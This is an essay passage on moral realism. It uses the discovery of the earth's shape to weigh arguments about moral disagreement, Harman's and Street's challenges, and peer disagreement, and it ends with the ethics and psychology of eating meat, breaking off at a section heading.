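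The Notre Dame dissertation offers the realist another explanation, that philosophers disagree about what we have reason to do because they have different evidence. They have mostly read the same books, so the difference may lie in how particular cases strike them. A painless slaughter may seem wrong to one philosopher and not to her colleague. But if such impressions count as evidence, two people who differ about a case will rarely have the same evidence, and hardly any moral disagreement will be radical. Hardly any disagreement about whether a joke is funny would be radical either. If the impressions don't count, it is unclear what evidence the philosophers fail to share. So realists and their opponents can agree about everything that happened in a seminar and still dispute whether anyone in it made a mistake.

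### Is moral opinion converging?

Philosophers may just need more time to reach agreement. Parfit stressed that secular ethics is young, and compared it with science before the scientific revolution, when religion had also held back research into the natural world. This is a fair reason not to treat the present state of ethics as final. But Parfit didn't say when the agreement he hoped for should come, so no amount of further disagreement could refute that hope. Leiter can reply that Kantians and utilitarians have already had two centuries, which is a long time. Only about fifty years passed between Newton's calculation of the Earth's flattening and the expeditions that confirmed it is flattened at the poles.

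Other realists say that moral views have already begun to converge outside philosophy departments. Michael Huemer (2016) points to a long liberal trend in which people have turned against slavery, torture and the subordination of women. If moral opinions merely reflected local custom, one might expect them to change in different directions, but they seem to have moved the same way in many places. Huemer thinks the best explanation is that people have been getting closer to the moral truth.

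These examples support realism better than agreement about murder would. Rachels points out that no society could last if it let its infants die, if nobody could expect to hear the truth, or if people were free to kill each other. Every surviving society would therefore have rules about these things whether or not there were moral facts. But societies that kept slaves lasted for thousands of years, so the need to survive does not explain why people came to condemn slavery.

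Convergence by itself does not favour realism either. Wright rejects moral realism but allows that moral thinking may improve and that opinions may gradually converge as people refine their standards. Whether the trend supports realism depends on what has driven it, and several things other than the discovery of moral facts could have done so.

| Explanation | How it would change opinion | What we should find if it is right |
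|---|---|---|
| Discovery | People notice reasons they had overlooked | Societies with little contact reach the same view, and people change their minds even when it costs them something |
| Wealth | Rich societies can manage without forced labour and can pay for police work that does not rely on extracting confessions | Opinion follows income and slips back in long slumps |
| Trade | People who profit from dealing with strangers start to treat them as equals | Ports and market towns change before the countryside |
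| Power | Groups or states that grow stronger impose their views | New laws and new rulers come first and opinion follows |
| Imitation | People copy societies they admire | Change spreads outwards from a few places along lines of contact |

The trend toward moral agreement is weaker evidence if countries imitated one another. Measurements made with pendulums and surveying chains are prone to different errors, so their agreement about the earth's shape was strong evidence. If forty countries condemned slavery because two admired countries had done so, their agreement would count as two pieces of evidence at most. Slavery and torture are also biased examples, since they come to mind because opinion about them has moved so far. A fair test would use a list of issues drawn up by someone who didn't know which had converged.

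More than one of these explanations can be true. Wealth might change opinion by removing a bias. Once slave owners could live comfortably without slaves, they had less reason to hide from themselves that slavery was wrong. A realist can therefore accept that opinion followed income and still say that people discovered a moral truth. Distinguishing discovery from self-interest requires cases in which growing wealth gives people a stronger motive to keep their old opinion.

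Changing opinions about eating meat may help show whether people discover moral truths. As families grow richer, they can afford more meat and so have more to lose by deciding that slaughter is wrong. Suppose opinion nevertheless turned against slaughter in several countries that had not copied one another, before anyone sold a cheap and convincing substitute. Discovery would explain that change much better than self-interest or imitation would. If opinion turned only after the substitute arrived, a realist could still say that people were finally free to see the truth, but someone who thinks there is no such truth would have expected the same result.

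## Is there anything in ethics that does the work of measurement?

The earth's shape helps cause the observations that reveal it, such as its curved shadow on the moon and the surveyors' measurements in Lapland and Peru. A change of opinion about slaughter would be the same kind of evidence only if the wrongness of slaughter helped cause the change.

### Protons and burning cats

Gilbert Harman argued that wrongness does not seem to play this part. In *Ethics and observation*, the opening chapter of his 1977 book, he first grants that people can test moral principles to some extent. One such principle is that we should always choose five people alive and one dead over one alive and five dead. A doctor who can save either one badly injured accident victim or five others should save the five, which fits the principle. But if five patients each need a different organ, and a healthy man with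 matching tissue is in the hospital for routine tests, the principle implies that the doctor should cut him up to save them. That would plainly be wrong, so the principle fails.

This test only compares a principle with our feelings about imagined cases. Physicists run thought experiments too, but they can also test their hypotheses against the world. Harman asks whether anyone could do the same in ethics by observing that an act is wrong. If you turned a corner and saw some children pour petrol on a cat and set it alight, you could see that this was wrong without having to work it out. Harman allows that in one sense this is an observation. He says that all observation depends on concepts and theories, and that nobody could see children burning a cat without already knowing a good deal about children, cats and fire.

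Harman finds the difference in what explains the observation. A physicist sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber, a sealed container in which fast particles leave visible tracks, and thinks, "There goes a proton". His training helps explain the thought, but it is also reasonable to suppose that a proton caused the trail. If his training explained the thought just as well without a proton, the thought would not be evidence of one. Now suppose you see children burning a cat and think that what they are doing is wrong. According to the summary of Harman's view in Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2022*, the best explanation of your thought is that you believe cruelty towards animals is wrong. We also have to assume that there were children and a burning cat, but we don't seem to need to assume that the act really was wrong.

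Harman thinks that even when wrongness seems to be a cause, the actual cause is something else. Suppose the children burned the cat precisely because doing so was wrong. Then their *belief* that it was wrong caused them to do it, and they would have done the same if the belief had been false.

Harman concluded that we have to take seriously the possibility that there are no moral facts. Many people find this incredible, since it seems to imply that slavery was not unjust. Harman replied that people once found it difficult to believe that the earth was round, though it was. Realists use the shape of the earth to answer the cultural differences argument, but their opponents can use it just as well to argue that a shocking view may still be true.

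### If Hitler had not been depraved

Nicholas Sturgeon, a realist, replied that we often explain things by appealing to moral facts, as when we say that Hitler ordered the extermination of the Jews because he was morally depraved. MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics* sets out the test Sturgeon proposed for such claims. If an assumption is completely irrelevant to explaining a fact, the fact would still have been true if the assumption had been false. So we should ask whether Hitler would still have given the order if he had not been depraved.

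To answer, we have to imagine him without the racism, paranoia and self-aggrandisement that made him depraved, because two people cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. (Philosophers say that moral facts *supervene* on non-moral ones.) Without those traits, he would not have given the order. Similarly, if slavery had been less bad, it would have caused less suffering, and the movement against it would probably have grown more slowly. If the children had not been acting wrongly, they would not have been burning a cat, and you would not have condemned them.

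Some moral explanations fail the test. A man who hates children and condemns anything they enjoy would have condemned these children whatever they were doing, so the wrongness of what they did does not explain his judgement.

Harman may have meant a different comparison, in which the petrol, the fire and the cat's agony stay the same and only the wrongness is missing. You would still have condemned the children. Sturgeon accepts this, but says that the same is true of the proton. If the vapour trail and the physicist's training were the same, but his theory was badly wrong and such trails had nothing to do with protons, he would still have thought, "There goes a proton". So moral facts and protons both pass the test on one reading and fail it on the other.

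In his rejoinder, Harman denied that passing the test is enough. Someone could believe that wrongness exists and always accompanies acts such as burning cats, but has no effects. That person would still agree that you would not have condemned the children if they had not been acting wrongly. To show that wrongness helps explain your judgement, Sturgeon would have to say how it affects you, and nobody believes that it alters the light entering your eyes. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin mocked the idea of moral particles, which he called "morons".

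Sturgeon replied that this standard would rule out much of science. Pain depends on physical events in the body, but we do not conclude that pain has no effects. Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit offer a way to understand such explanations. When boiling water cracks a sealed glass flask, particular molecules break the glass. We can still explain the crack by the temperature, because at that temperature some molecules or other were bound to break it. Hitler's depravity may explain his conduct in a similar way, because a man like that was likely to do something monstrous in one form or another.

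This is a reasonable defence of explanations that cite a person's character. But passing Sturgeon's test does not establish that there are moral facts, because deliciousness passes it too. For a plate of sushi not to have been delicious, the chef would have had to use worse fish, and then the diner would not have praised it. Anyone who assumes that deliciousness is objective, and that good fresh sushi has it, can say that it explains the diner's praise. Sturgeon likewise assumes that there are moral facts, though only for the sake of argument, because he wants to show that Harman has found no special problem for ethics.

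The physicist and the moral observer still differ. The physicist can check his theory of vapour trails by other means, for example by measuring how far a magnetic field bends the particle's path. The surveyors could likewise check their results with pendulums. To make a similar check, a moral observer would need some way of detecting wrongness that did not rely on moral judgement.

### Making wrongness a cause

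Naturalist realists try to supply a counterpart to measurement in ethics. They hold that moral facts are natural facts, in roughly the way that water is H2O, and that they have ordinary causes and effects. Harman himself allowed for this possibility. Facts about the average American do not explain anything that a particular American does, but we can have evidence for them because they sum up facts about particular Americans. Moral facts might also sum up facts of another kind.

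The American philosopher Richard Boyd argued that goodness is a cluster of things, such as friendship and cooperation, that satisfy human needs and tend to sustain one another. On this view, a government that shortened the working week and recorded what happened to people's friendships would be collecting evidence about what is good. Boyd wrote that "observations will play the same role in moral inquiry" as in other empirical inquiries about people (quoted in a student essay from MIT OpenCourseWare).

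Peter Railton, another American naturalist, explains how injustice could have observable effects. A society that ignores the interests of some group tends to produce discontent and unrest, which put pressure on it to take those interests into account. Injustice would then be one of the causes of the protests against it. Even if this account is right about human societies, it offers little help with the dispute over meat, because pigs cannot organise protests against their treatment.

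Naturalism makes part of ethics measurable. Researchers can measure cortisol in a pig before slaughter, as Cohen and Nisbett did in students they had insulted. But a farmer can accept every reading and deny that this much stress makes slaughter wrong, while a defender of animal rights can say that killing the pig would be wrong even if it felt no stress. Newton's followers and Cassini's agreed on what longer degrees in the north would mean for the shape of the earth. The farmer and his critic do not agree on what cortisol readings mean for the morality of slaughter, and a better instrument would not change that.

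Other realists, including Enoch and Shafer-Landau, are non-naturalists. They believe that moral facts are a distinct kind of fact and do not cause anything. They can therefore accept much of what Harman says about explanation, but they deny that we should believe only in facts that help to explain observations. Because they think moral facts do not cause our moral beliefs, they need another way to explain how people find out what is wrong, and many appeal to intuition.

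### Seeming wrong and looking round

In this debate, an intuition is something that seems true when you think about it carefully, not a hunch. In 2025 a moral realist vigorously restated the case for trusting moral intuitions to open a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who want to use evidence and reason to do as much good as they can.

He argues that if you seem to see a table, you are entitled to believe there is one unless you have a good reason to doubt it, even though you might be hallucinating. Likewise, he says, torturing babies seems wrong whatever anyone thinks about it, so you are entitled to believe that it is. He is more confident of this than that the table exists. He adds that all our most basic beliefs, including the belief that a statement and its denial cannot both be true, depend on how things seem. Intuitions sometimes mislead us, as when two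 events together seem more likely than one of them alone, but he thinks we discover such mistakes only by relying on other intuitions.

A critic on the forum raised several objections:

- Intuitions are reliable only where experience regularly corrects them, and moral intuitions get little or no correction of this kind.
- It is not enough to have intuitions. A realist also has to explain how the truth about morality could have led people to have accurate ones.
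- If two friends cannot settle by reasoning whether chocolate or vanilla is the better flavour, we conclude that there is no right answer, and we should say the same about moral disputes that nobody can settle.
- If realism were true, agents should agree more about morality as they became more intelligent. The critic, who would include artificial intelligence in this test, would be surprised if it turned out that way.

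The third objection is the weakest, because it infers that there is no answer from the lack of a method for finding one. The first two are more serious, though a realist can fairly reply that nobody can prove that eyesight is reliable without using eyesight or some other sense. But our senses pass tests that they could have failed. If we reached for tables we could see and felt nothing there, we would stop trusting our eyes.

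The earth is an awkward example for anyone who wants to trust appearances, since it looks flat from the ground. People stopped trusting that appearance because it conflicted with others, such as the earth's round shadow on the moon, and because they could explain why a large sphere would look flat to someone standing on it. Moral appearances can also give way to others. Someone might stop thinking that hunting is harmless fun after watching a deer die slowly. But the new appearance is a moral one too, and another witness to the same death may see nothing wrong. If seeming true is enough to justify a belief, the two witnesses are equally justified in starting from opposite beliefs, and they need some other way to find out who is mistaken.

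### Adjusting principles to cases

The usual proposal is reflective equilibrium, the method of making principles and particular judgements fit together. Harman points out that it closely resembles what scientists do. When a principle conflicts with an observation, people in both fields sometimes revise the principle and sometimes reject the observation as biased or careless. Suppose a woman believes it is wrong to hurt animals for pleasure but sees nothing wrong with eating bacon, which she does not need and eats because she likes it. She can limit her principle to deliberate cruelty, or decide that habit has distorted her judgement about bacon.

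Sturgeon takes the resemblance further. A scientific hypothesis usually predicts nothing on its own, and scientists have to combine it with other assumptions to get a prediction. He thinks that moral principles work in the same way, and gives an example with two moral claims:

1. An act is wrong exactly when the agent could have done something else that would have produced a greater balance of pleasure over pain.
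2. It is always wrong to kill a human being deliberately.

Together, the two moral claims imply that whenever someone deliberately kills a human being, an alternative would have produced a greater balance of pleasure over pain. This implication is a claim about the world and contains no moral words. If even one killing prevented so much misery that no alternative would have produced a better balance, the implication would be false, and so would at least one of the two moral claims.

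But we could not tell which from the observation. Scientists have the same difficulty and deal with it by checking their assumptions separately. A physicist can test the law that a body falling from rest covers ½*gt*² in time *t*, where *g* is the strength of gravity. If the result is wrong, she can check her clock and ruler without assuming anything about how bodies fall. To check whether killing is always wrong, we have to rely on further moral judgements. And people who think that only pleasure and pain make an act right or wrong will not accept any reason for the second claim that doesn't depend on the first.

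Two people who start with different judgements may therefore each reach a consistent set of beliefs and still disagree. Surveyors increasingly agree as they collect more data because they are all measuring the same planet. A realist can say that moral judgements are all about the same moral facts, but that will lead people to agree only if enough of their initial judgements are roughly true.

### The Darwinian dilemma

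The American philosopher Sharon Street argues that realists have no good reason to think so. Her target in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) is wider than moral realism, since it includes any view on which truths about what is good, or about what we have reason to do, are independent of our attitudes. The argument has five steps:

1. Natural selection has had a great influence on what people value.
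2. A realist must say either that this influence has some relation to the mind-independent truth about value or that it has none.
3. If it has none, most of our judgements about value are probably mistaken.
4. If it has some, natural selection must have favoured ancestors who could grasp the truth about value, and that is a poor scientific explanation.
5. So realism leads either to an implausible scepticism or to bad science.

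To support the first step, Street points out that animals that were drawn to danger, or hostile to their own young, would soon have died out. People almost everywhere believe that they should protect their children, return favours and punish those who deliberately harm them, as we would expect if natural selection had shaped human values. Chimpanzees also seem inclined to help those who have groomed them or shared food with them.

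Street thinks our ancestors inherited simpler tendencies to feel that a situation called for a certain response, rather than moral opinions themselves, and that those tendencies shaped the opinions people later formed. Male lions kill cubs that are not their own, and the mothers are soon ready to mate with them. If we had evolved in that way, we would presumably have different considered views about infanticide. Street acknowledges that the evolutionary details are speculative and says her conclusion holds if they are roughly right.

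If the realist says that selection had nothing to do with the truth about value, then forming values under its influence would be like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. You might arrive, but only by luck. The realist can answer that reflection corrects our course, as a compass would. Street replies that we can only assess some of our values by relying on others, so if selection distorted them all, our reflection is distorted too.

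The realist may say instead that selection favoured people who could see what was really valuable. Street calls this the *tracking account*. Her alternative, the *adaptive link account*, is that valuing certain things made our ancestors behave in ways that led them to have more descendants, whether or not those things were valuable.

| What we observe | Tracking account | Adaptive link account |
|---|---|---|
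| People think they owe more to their own children than to strangers | They do, and it paid to know it | Parents who thought so took better care of their children, and more of the children survived |
| People tend to treat outsiders worse than members of their own group | No good explanation, if outsiders matter just as much | Help went to relatives and to those likely to return it |
| Nobody thinks that an object's being purple is a reason to scream at it | It isn't one | Screaming at purple things would have been useless |
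| People think it is more serious to kill a human being than a pig | It is more serious | People who thought so tended to leave more descendants |

Street prefers the adaptive link account because it is simpler and clearer, and because it explains why people have these particular values rather than others.

Her case centres on the contrast with beliefs about cliffs and predators. It helped our ancestors to believe that a predator was coming when one was, because it would have eaten those who failed to notice. That explanation has to mention the predator. Valuing their children helped them because people who valued their children looked after them, and this explanation works whether or not children really are valuable.

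### Can realists escape?

Selection did not give people true beliefs about the earth's shape either. Hardly anyone's survival depended on noticing a curve of eight inches in a mile, so the earth seemed flat to our ancestors. People discovered its true shape by reasoning. The realist on the Effective Altruism Forum gave a similar account of morality, in which evolution made people intelligent and their intelligence led them to moral truths. As evidence he mentioned beliefs with no obvious value for survival, such as that people far away matter as much as people nearby, and that the best of three things must also be better than the worst whenever it beats the middle one and the middle one beats the worst. The critic thought that concern for distant people probably comes more from influences such as Christianity and capitalism, and doubted that the realist could have persuaded early hunter-gatherers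 to share it.

Eratosthenes reasoned about the earth from the length of a shadow, and natural selection had given people eyes that see shadows fairly accurately. He did not need to trust his impression that the ground was flat. If Street is right, moral reasoning has no such reliable starting point, because all the values people reason from are as doubtful as that impression. The comparison with the earth therefore helps the realist only if selection left us with some reliable values.

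Some realists argue that natural selection did lead us to roughly correct values. Enoch suggests that survival is at least somewhat good. If so, selection tends to produce creatures with roughly correct values, because it favours those that value what helps them survive. Their values agree with the moral truth because both are connected to survival, much as two clocks agree because the same person set them. This is a counterexample to Street's claim that any relation between selection and the truth must be a tracking relation.

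Enoch's argument assumes that survival is good, but selection would have led us to believe this whether or not it was true. A lion that could do philosophy might likewise assume that killing other males' cubs was good, and conclude that evolution had led it to the moral truth. Enoch can reply that any defence of our senses also has to assume that some of our perceptions are accurate. *Three Challenges to Moral Realism* (Horn 2014) develops a general strategy for replies that avoid both sides of Street's dilemma, but concludes that these replies do not rescue realism from the wider problem of evolutionary influence.

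Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, defends the tracking account, arguing that the three main objections to it all fail. Naturalists have an advantage because, if goodness is a matter of satisfying needs, people could have evolved to notice it as they evolved to notice fires. Street answers that the problem remains, because people still have to decide which natural facts are the moral ones, and they will do so using values that came from selection.

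Another reply is that selection also shaped our sense of what counts as a good reason to *believe* something. If Street's argument refutes realism about what we should do, it may therefore also refute realism about what we should believe. Harvard University's *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) reports that many people find this second kind of realism much harder to give up. Without it, Street would have trouble saying that everyone ought to accept her conclusion, whatever their attitudes.

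Even if all these replies fail, Street has not shown that there are no mind-independent truths about value. Another Harvard University handout points out that her argument supports only the conclusion that either there are no such truths or we are hopelessly bad at finding them. Street rejects the second possibility as far-fetched and holds that truths about value depend on our attitudes.

The argument is also hard to use selectively. A vegetarian may welcome the last row of the table because it explains why people think killing a pig matters less, without assuming that it does. But selection also explains her pity for a squealing piglet if that pity is an offshoot of the tendency to protect human infants.

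### Checking the experts

People who cannot follow an astronomer's calculations and have no opinion about how the moon moves can still find out whether she is any good. She predicts when an eclipse will begin, and they look at the sky and a clock. If two astronomers disagree, anyone can compare their records and trust the one whose predictions have been more accurate.

Sarah McGrath argues that ethics has no comparable check. According to Bio(un)ethical's *Are there moral experts?*, a podcast interview with her, she thinks moral expertise is no more suspicious in principle than any other kind, but that moral experts are especially hard to identify. The philosopher Michael Cholbi argues that nobody can be a moral expert without knowing and using the correct or best moral theory. To recognise an expert by that standard, we would already need to know a good deal about which theory is correct.

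Ethics has partial checks on people's judgment. We can check whether someone has the non-moral facts right, contradicts herself or has something to gain from her opinion, and how she judges cases on which nearly everyone agrees. These checks can expose a bad judge, but we cannot use them to decide between a careful vegetarian and a careful farmer who both pass. If the vegetarian counts the farmer a worse judge because she thinks he is wrong about how pigs may be treated, she assumes what they disagree about.

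Prindle Institute's *What Should You Do in the Face of Moral Disagreement?* explains how McGrath gets from this problem to a conclusion about confidence. Epistemic peers are equally intelligent and well informed about a subject, and she assumes that we should give their opinions as much weight as our own. She also assumes that we should treat other people as our peers on moral questions if we have no independent way to identify better moral judges.

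A simple calculation shows how much a record would help. Suppose the vegetarian starts out undecided, with a probability of 50 per cent that it is wrong to kill pigs for food. She knows that her considered judgements on such questions are right 80 per cent of the time. When she judges that it is wrong, the probability rises to 80 per cent. Then she learns that the farmer, who thought about it separately, has reached the opposite judgement. If his judgements are right with probability *r*, the probability that she is right becomes

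0.8 × (1 − *r*) ÷ [0.8 × (1 − *r*) + 0.2 × *r*].

If he is as reliable as she is, so that *r* is 0.8, the answer is 50 per cent, which is where she started. If he is right only 60 per cent of the time, it is about 73 per cent. Astronomers can often estimate such figures from past predictions. In ethics nobody can count how often either person has been right without first deciding who was right, so the vegetarian has no record that would justify giving the farmer the lower figure.

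Philosophers called conciliationists think that she should become less confident. Defenders of steadfastness think that she may keep her belief, for instance because her reasons really are better, but the farmer can say the same about his reasons. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, capable philosophers also reject conciliationism, so conciliationists seem committed to becoming less confident of their own view.

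The argument from peer disagreement has a limited effect on ethics in any case. McGrath does not count people with very unusual opinions as peers, so the few philosophers who deny that pain is bad do not give everyone else a reason to doubt it.

In *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages* (2014), Ben Sherman objects to McGrath's view that, on controversial questions, we have no reason to think our opponents are more likely to be mistaken than we are. McGrath had already conceded to another critic, Nathan King, that this need not always have been true. Sherman argues that it isn't true now for supporters of gender equality and marriage equality, who can reasonably think they are better placed than their opponents to judge those questions.

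The clearest advantage of this kind can be established without settling the moral question. If the farmer thinks it is fine to kill pigs because they feel no pain, the vegetarian can show that he is mistaken about pigs and give his opinion less weight. Once he accepts the same facts and still disagrees, she loses that reason for discounting his judgement. She may still be right about slaughter, but unless she has another advantage, she has no good reason to be much more confident than he is.

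## How far do views on animals and rights depend on attitudes?

A vegetarian and a farmer who agree about everything a pig feels, and still disagree about killing it, seem to care about different things. Their disagreement might suggest that moral beliefs depend on attitudes such as sympathy, disgust and loyalty. "Depend on" can mean at least three things here, and only one of them directly contradicts realism, so this dependence may not make ethics different from geography.

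### Causing a belief and making it true

Take a woman's belief that it is wrong to kill pigs for food. Someone who says that this belief depends on attitudes could mean any of the following:

- Her attitudes *cause* the belief. She may hold it because she once felt sorry for some pigs in a lorry on the motorway.
- Her attitudes are *part of* the belief. On this view, a person who did not object to killing pigs in the least could say that it was wrong, but could not sincerely think so.
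- Somebody's attitudes make the belief *true*. On this view, killing pigs is wrong because she disapproves of it, or because her society does.

A realist can accept that attitudes cause moral beliefs, because what causes a belief often differs from what makes it true. Distrust kept John Hampden from accepting the result of the Old Bedford Canal experiment, and many flat-earthers today hold their belief partly out of loyalty to a group. We do not infer from this that the earth's shape depends on distrust or loyalty. So evidence that feelings drive opinions about meat does not, on its own, show that the question about meat differs in kind from the one about the earth.

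The claim that attitudes are part of moral beliefs threatens realism only if expressivists are right that moral judgements describe nothing. A judgement can combine an attitude with a belief. A farmer who calls rats vermin expresses hostility towards them and also claims, truly or falsely, that they do damage.

Realists have to deny that attitudes make moral beliefs true. The simplest form of that claim is a crude subjectivism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with Jane and Eric. When Jane says that eating meat is wrong, she reports that she disapproves of it, and when Eric denies it, he reports that he does not disapprove. Both reports can be true, so on this view Jane and Eric do not contradict each other, though they seem to. The English philosopher G. E. Moore made this objection in 1912. Subjectivism also implies that Jane could find out whether eating meat is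 wrong by examining her feelings, without learning anything about animals.

### What investigation could settle about meat

The main non-moral questions about meat are which animals feel pain, how farms treat them, what people need to eat, and how much land and grain it takes to produce meat.

The hardest of these questions is which animals are sentient, meaning able to feel things such as pain and pleasure. Several hundred researchers have signed the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness (2024), which finds strong scientific support for consciousness in mammals and birds. It claims only a realistic possibility of consciousness in reptiles, amphibians, fish, octopuses, crabs and insects.

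Evidence about animal pain is difficult to interpret, as studies of fish show. In experiments published in 2003, the biologist Lynne Sneddon and her colleagues injected acid into the lips of trout. The trout rubbed their lips on the gravel and took longer to start eating again, and morphine reduced these effects. The neuroscientist Brian Key objects that fish lack a cortex, which he thinks humans need to feel pain. Others reply that a different part of a fish's brain may serve the same function. Nobody can measure pain as directly as surveyors measured a degree of latitude, but whether a trout is in pain does not depend on anyone's attitude towards trout.

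The facts about farms are clearer. *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2023) cites estimates that if everyone in the United States ate 3 per cent less meat, farmers would raise and kill 256 million fewer land animals a year, 98 per cent of which would have lived in factory farms. The professional association of American dietitians holds that well-planned vegetarian and vegan diets can meet adults' nutritional needs, though vegans have to get vitamin B12 from supplements or fortified food. Meat is also an inefficient way to feed people. *Educational Presentations Reduce Meat Consumption Across Two Universities* (Hankins, Balhatchet and colleagues, 2025) includes an estimate that only 7 to 8 per cent of the calories and protein that farm animals eat ends up in food for people, and only 3 per cent for beef.

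### Singer, Regan and Carruthers

A farmer and a vegetarian who agreed on all these facts could still disagree about how much a pig's pain matters and whether anyone owes a pig anything. Three philosophers have given well-known, incompatible answers.

Peter Singer argued in *Animal Liberation* (1975) that like interests count equally, no matter who has them. He held that a pig's pain is as bad as an equally intense human pain, and that discounting it because of the pig's species is a prejudice like racism. People may still treat pigs and humans differently where their interests differ, since a pig has no interest in learning to read. As a utilitarian, Singer adds up the interests on each side, so a large enough benefit could in principle justify harming an animal. He says he was never especially fond of animals. If so, affection did not cause his belief, though his sense of fairness may have.

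Tom Regan, an American philosopher, rejected adding up benefits and harms to decide how animals may be treated. In *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983) he argued that some animals are "subjects of a life", with desires, memories, expectations and a welfare of their own. He included at least normal mammals more than a year old. He argued that such animals have a right to respectful treatment that no total benefit to others can override. He concluded that farming them for meat is wrong even if the farmer treats them well.

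Peter Carruthers, a British philosopher, argued in *The Animals Issue* (1992) that moral rules are the ones rational agents would agree on to govern how they live together. On this view, we owe pigs nothing directly because they cannot make or keep agreements. Cruelty to a pig may still be wrong because it reveals bad character or upsets people who care about animals. One objection is that babies cannot make agreements either. Carruthers replies that rational agents would agree to protect every human being, because a rule that left some out would be open to abuse and threaten social stability. His critics answer that this protects babies for the wrong reason. Carruthers can accept that animals suffer, because he thinks their suffering gives them no direct claim on us.

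The three views give different verdicts even when a case leaves no doubt about the facts.

| Case | Singer | Regan | Carruthers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A farmer keeps sows in crates too narrow to turn round in, so that pork is cheaper | Wrong, because the suffering outweighs the saving | Wrong, because it violates the sows' rights | Wrongs no sow, though it may show that the farmer is callous |
| A farmer painlessly kills a pig that has had a good life, and raises an equally happy one in its place | Possibly permissible, if the pig had no desires about its future | Wrong | Wrongs no pig |
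| A painful experiment on one pig would certainly save thousands of people | Permissible in principle, if the researcher would also accept it on a human being with a similar mind | Wrong | Permissible |

Further study of pigs would not show which column is correct, but people can still argue for or against each one. Each philosopher has to accept something that many people find hard to believe: Singer that it could be right to experiment on a human being, Regan that it would be wrong to use one pig to save thousands of people, and Carruthers that torturing a pig does not wrong the pig.

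The disagreement matters less in practice than the table suggests. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020), in *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, report a widespread though imperfect consensus among philosophers who write on the subject that it would generally be morally better for North Americans to eat less factory-farmed meat. They list Singer and Regan, who start from different principles, alongside the conservative Roger Scruton. A realist might compare this agreement to pendulums and surveying chains giving the same shape for the earth. But philosophers who already worry about animals are more likely to write about meat. The consensus also covers only factory farming, and philosophers still dispute whether it is wrong to kill a well-kept pig painlessly.

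### Property and need

Disputes about human rights divide in the same way. Suppose a government taxes a surgeon's honestly earned salary to pay for the treatment of a stranger who would otherwise die. Some of the disagreement over this tax is about effects that economists can study, such as whether surgeons would work less and whether a charity would treat more people for the same money.

Two people who agreed on all the effects could still disagree about the tax. The American philosopher Robert Nozick argued in 1974 that people have rights over what they have fairly acquired, and that taxing earnings is on a par with forced labour. In his view, the stranger's need would make a gift admirable but would not entitle anyone to take the money. An egalitarian can answer that ownership is a set of rules, and that no one can fairly impose rules under which some people die because they lack money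 while others have plenty.

Both sides can believe in human rights, and even endorse every article of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948, without settling whether the tax is just. The Declaration includes a right to own property and a right to a standard of living adequate for health, including food and medical care, but it does not specify which takes priority when they conflict.

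### Eating beef and thinking about cows

These analyses separate non-moral beliefs from moral ones more neatly than people do. Psychologists have found that wanting to eat an animal can affect what people believe about its mind.

Most people like animals and also like eating them, which psychologists call the meat paradox. They can reduce the discomfort this causes by thinking that the animals matter less or feel less. Loughnan, Haslam and Bastian (2010), in *The role of meat consumption in the denial of moral status*, asked participants to eat either dried beef or dried nuts and then questioned them about animals. Those who had eaten beef felt less obligation to show concern for animals in general and gave a cow a lower moral status. Eating beef also indirectly led them to see the cow as less capable of suffering.

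Bastian, Loughnan and colleagues (2012), in *Don't Mind Meat?*, followed this up with three studies of Australian students. In the first, 63 meat-eaters rated 32 animals for ten mental capacities, such as fear, pain and memory. The more of these capacities people saw in an animal, the less willing they were to eat it (a correlation of −0.42) and the more wrong they thought eating it would be (0.80). This need not be a sign of bias, since a gorilla probably does have a richer mental life than a snail, and people may reasonably take that into account when they decide what to eat.

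In the second study, 66 meat-eaters saw a picture of a cow or a sheep that would spend its time grazing, and later a picture of the other animal, which would go to an abattoir. On a seven-point scale, they rated the grazing animal's mental capacities at 4.30 on average and those of the animal bound for the abattoir at 4.08. But the animal bound for the abattoir always came second, so perhaps people gave lower ratings the second time regardless of the animal's fate.

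The third study addressed this problem. The experimenters had 120 students rate the mind of a cow or a sheep and later write an essay about how meat gets from the farm to the supermarket. Half expected to eat roast beef or lamb afterwards, and the other half apples. The food sat on the table as they wrote. They then rated the mind of the animal whose meat they had written about. The average rating fell from 4.31 to 4.03 among students expecting meat, but barely changed among those expecting apples, from 4.40 to 4.38. Since both groups gave ratings twice and wrote the same kind of essay, the prospect of eating the meat is the most likely cause of the difference. Students whose ratings fell further also reported slightly less negative emotion.

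In *Revisiting the Motivated Denial of Mind to Animals Used for Food*, Jacobs, Wang and colleagues (2024) repeated the first two studies with 959 meat-eaters recruited online in the United States. The correlations were almost the same. The abattoir again lowered ratings, from 4.81 to 4.66, though the effect was somewhat smaller (0.30 of a standard deviation, compared with 0.40 in the original). They did not repeat the third study, which provides the best evidence that appetite is responsible, and they kept the original order, with the abattoir last.

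They found the strong correlations by comparing animals with one another. When they compared people, participants who attributed richer minds to animals in general were hardly less willing to eat them (−0.06). A referee whose comments appear with Chambers (2024), *Confirmatory evidence that the denial of animal minds explains the "meat paradox"*, asked whether the correlation between animals might depend on which ones the researchers had picked. Another team had found no such link using a list with more mammals and birds.

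Appetite may not be the only cause either. Bratanova, Loughnan and Bastian (2011), in *The effect of categorization as food on the perceived moral standing*, told 80 Americans about a tree kangaroo in Papua New Guinea, an animal none of them was likely to eat. Participants who read that local people cook it thought it would suffer less if harmed than the other participants did. It made no difference whether the local people hunted the kangaroos or only collected ones that storms had knocked out of trees. Just thinking of an animal as food may therefore draw attention to its flavour and away from its feelings, even among people who don't eat that animal and so have nothing to excuse.

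Motives still seem to matter. In two studies of 355 and 251 people, Tan, Bastian and Smillie, in *Meating of the Minds*, found that those more committed to eating meat denied animals' minds more strongly when reminded that meat involves suffering. People's eating habits probably have a small effect on what they believe about animals' minds, partly because they want to feel better and partly because of how they classify the animals.

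If attitudes distort beliefs about what cows can feel, some disputes that look purely moral may rest on non-moral mistakes, which would help the realist in one respect. Such distortion also means that two people who think they agree on the facts about pigs may have different beliefs about what pigs are like.

### A class on meat

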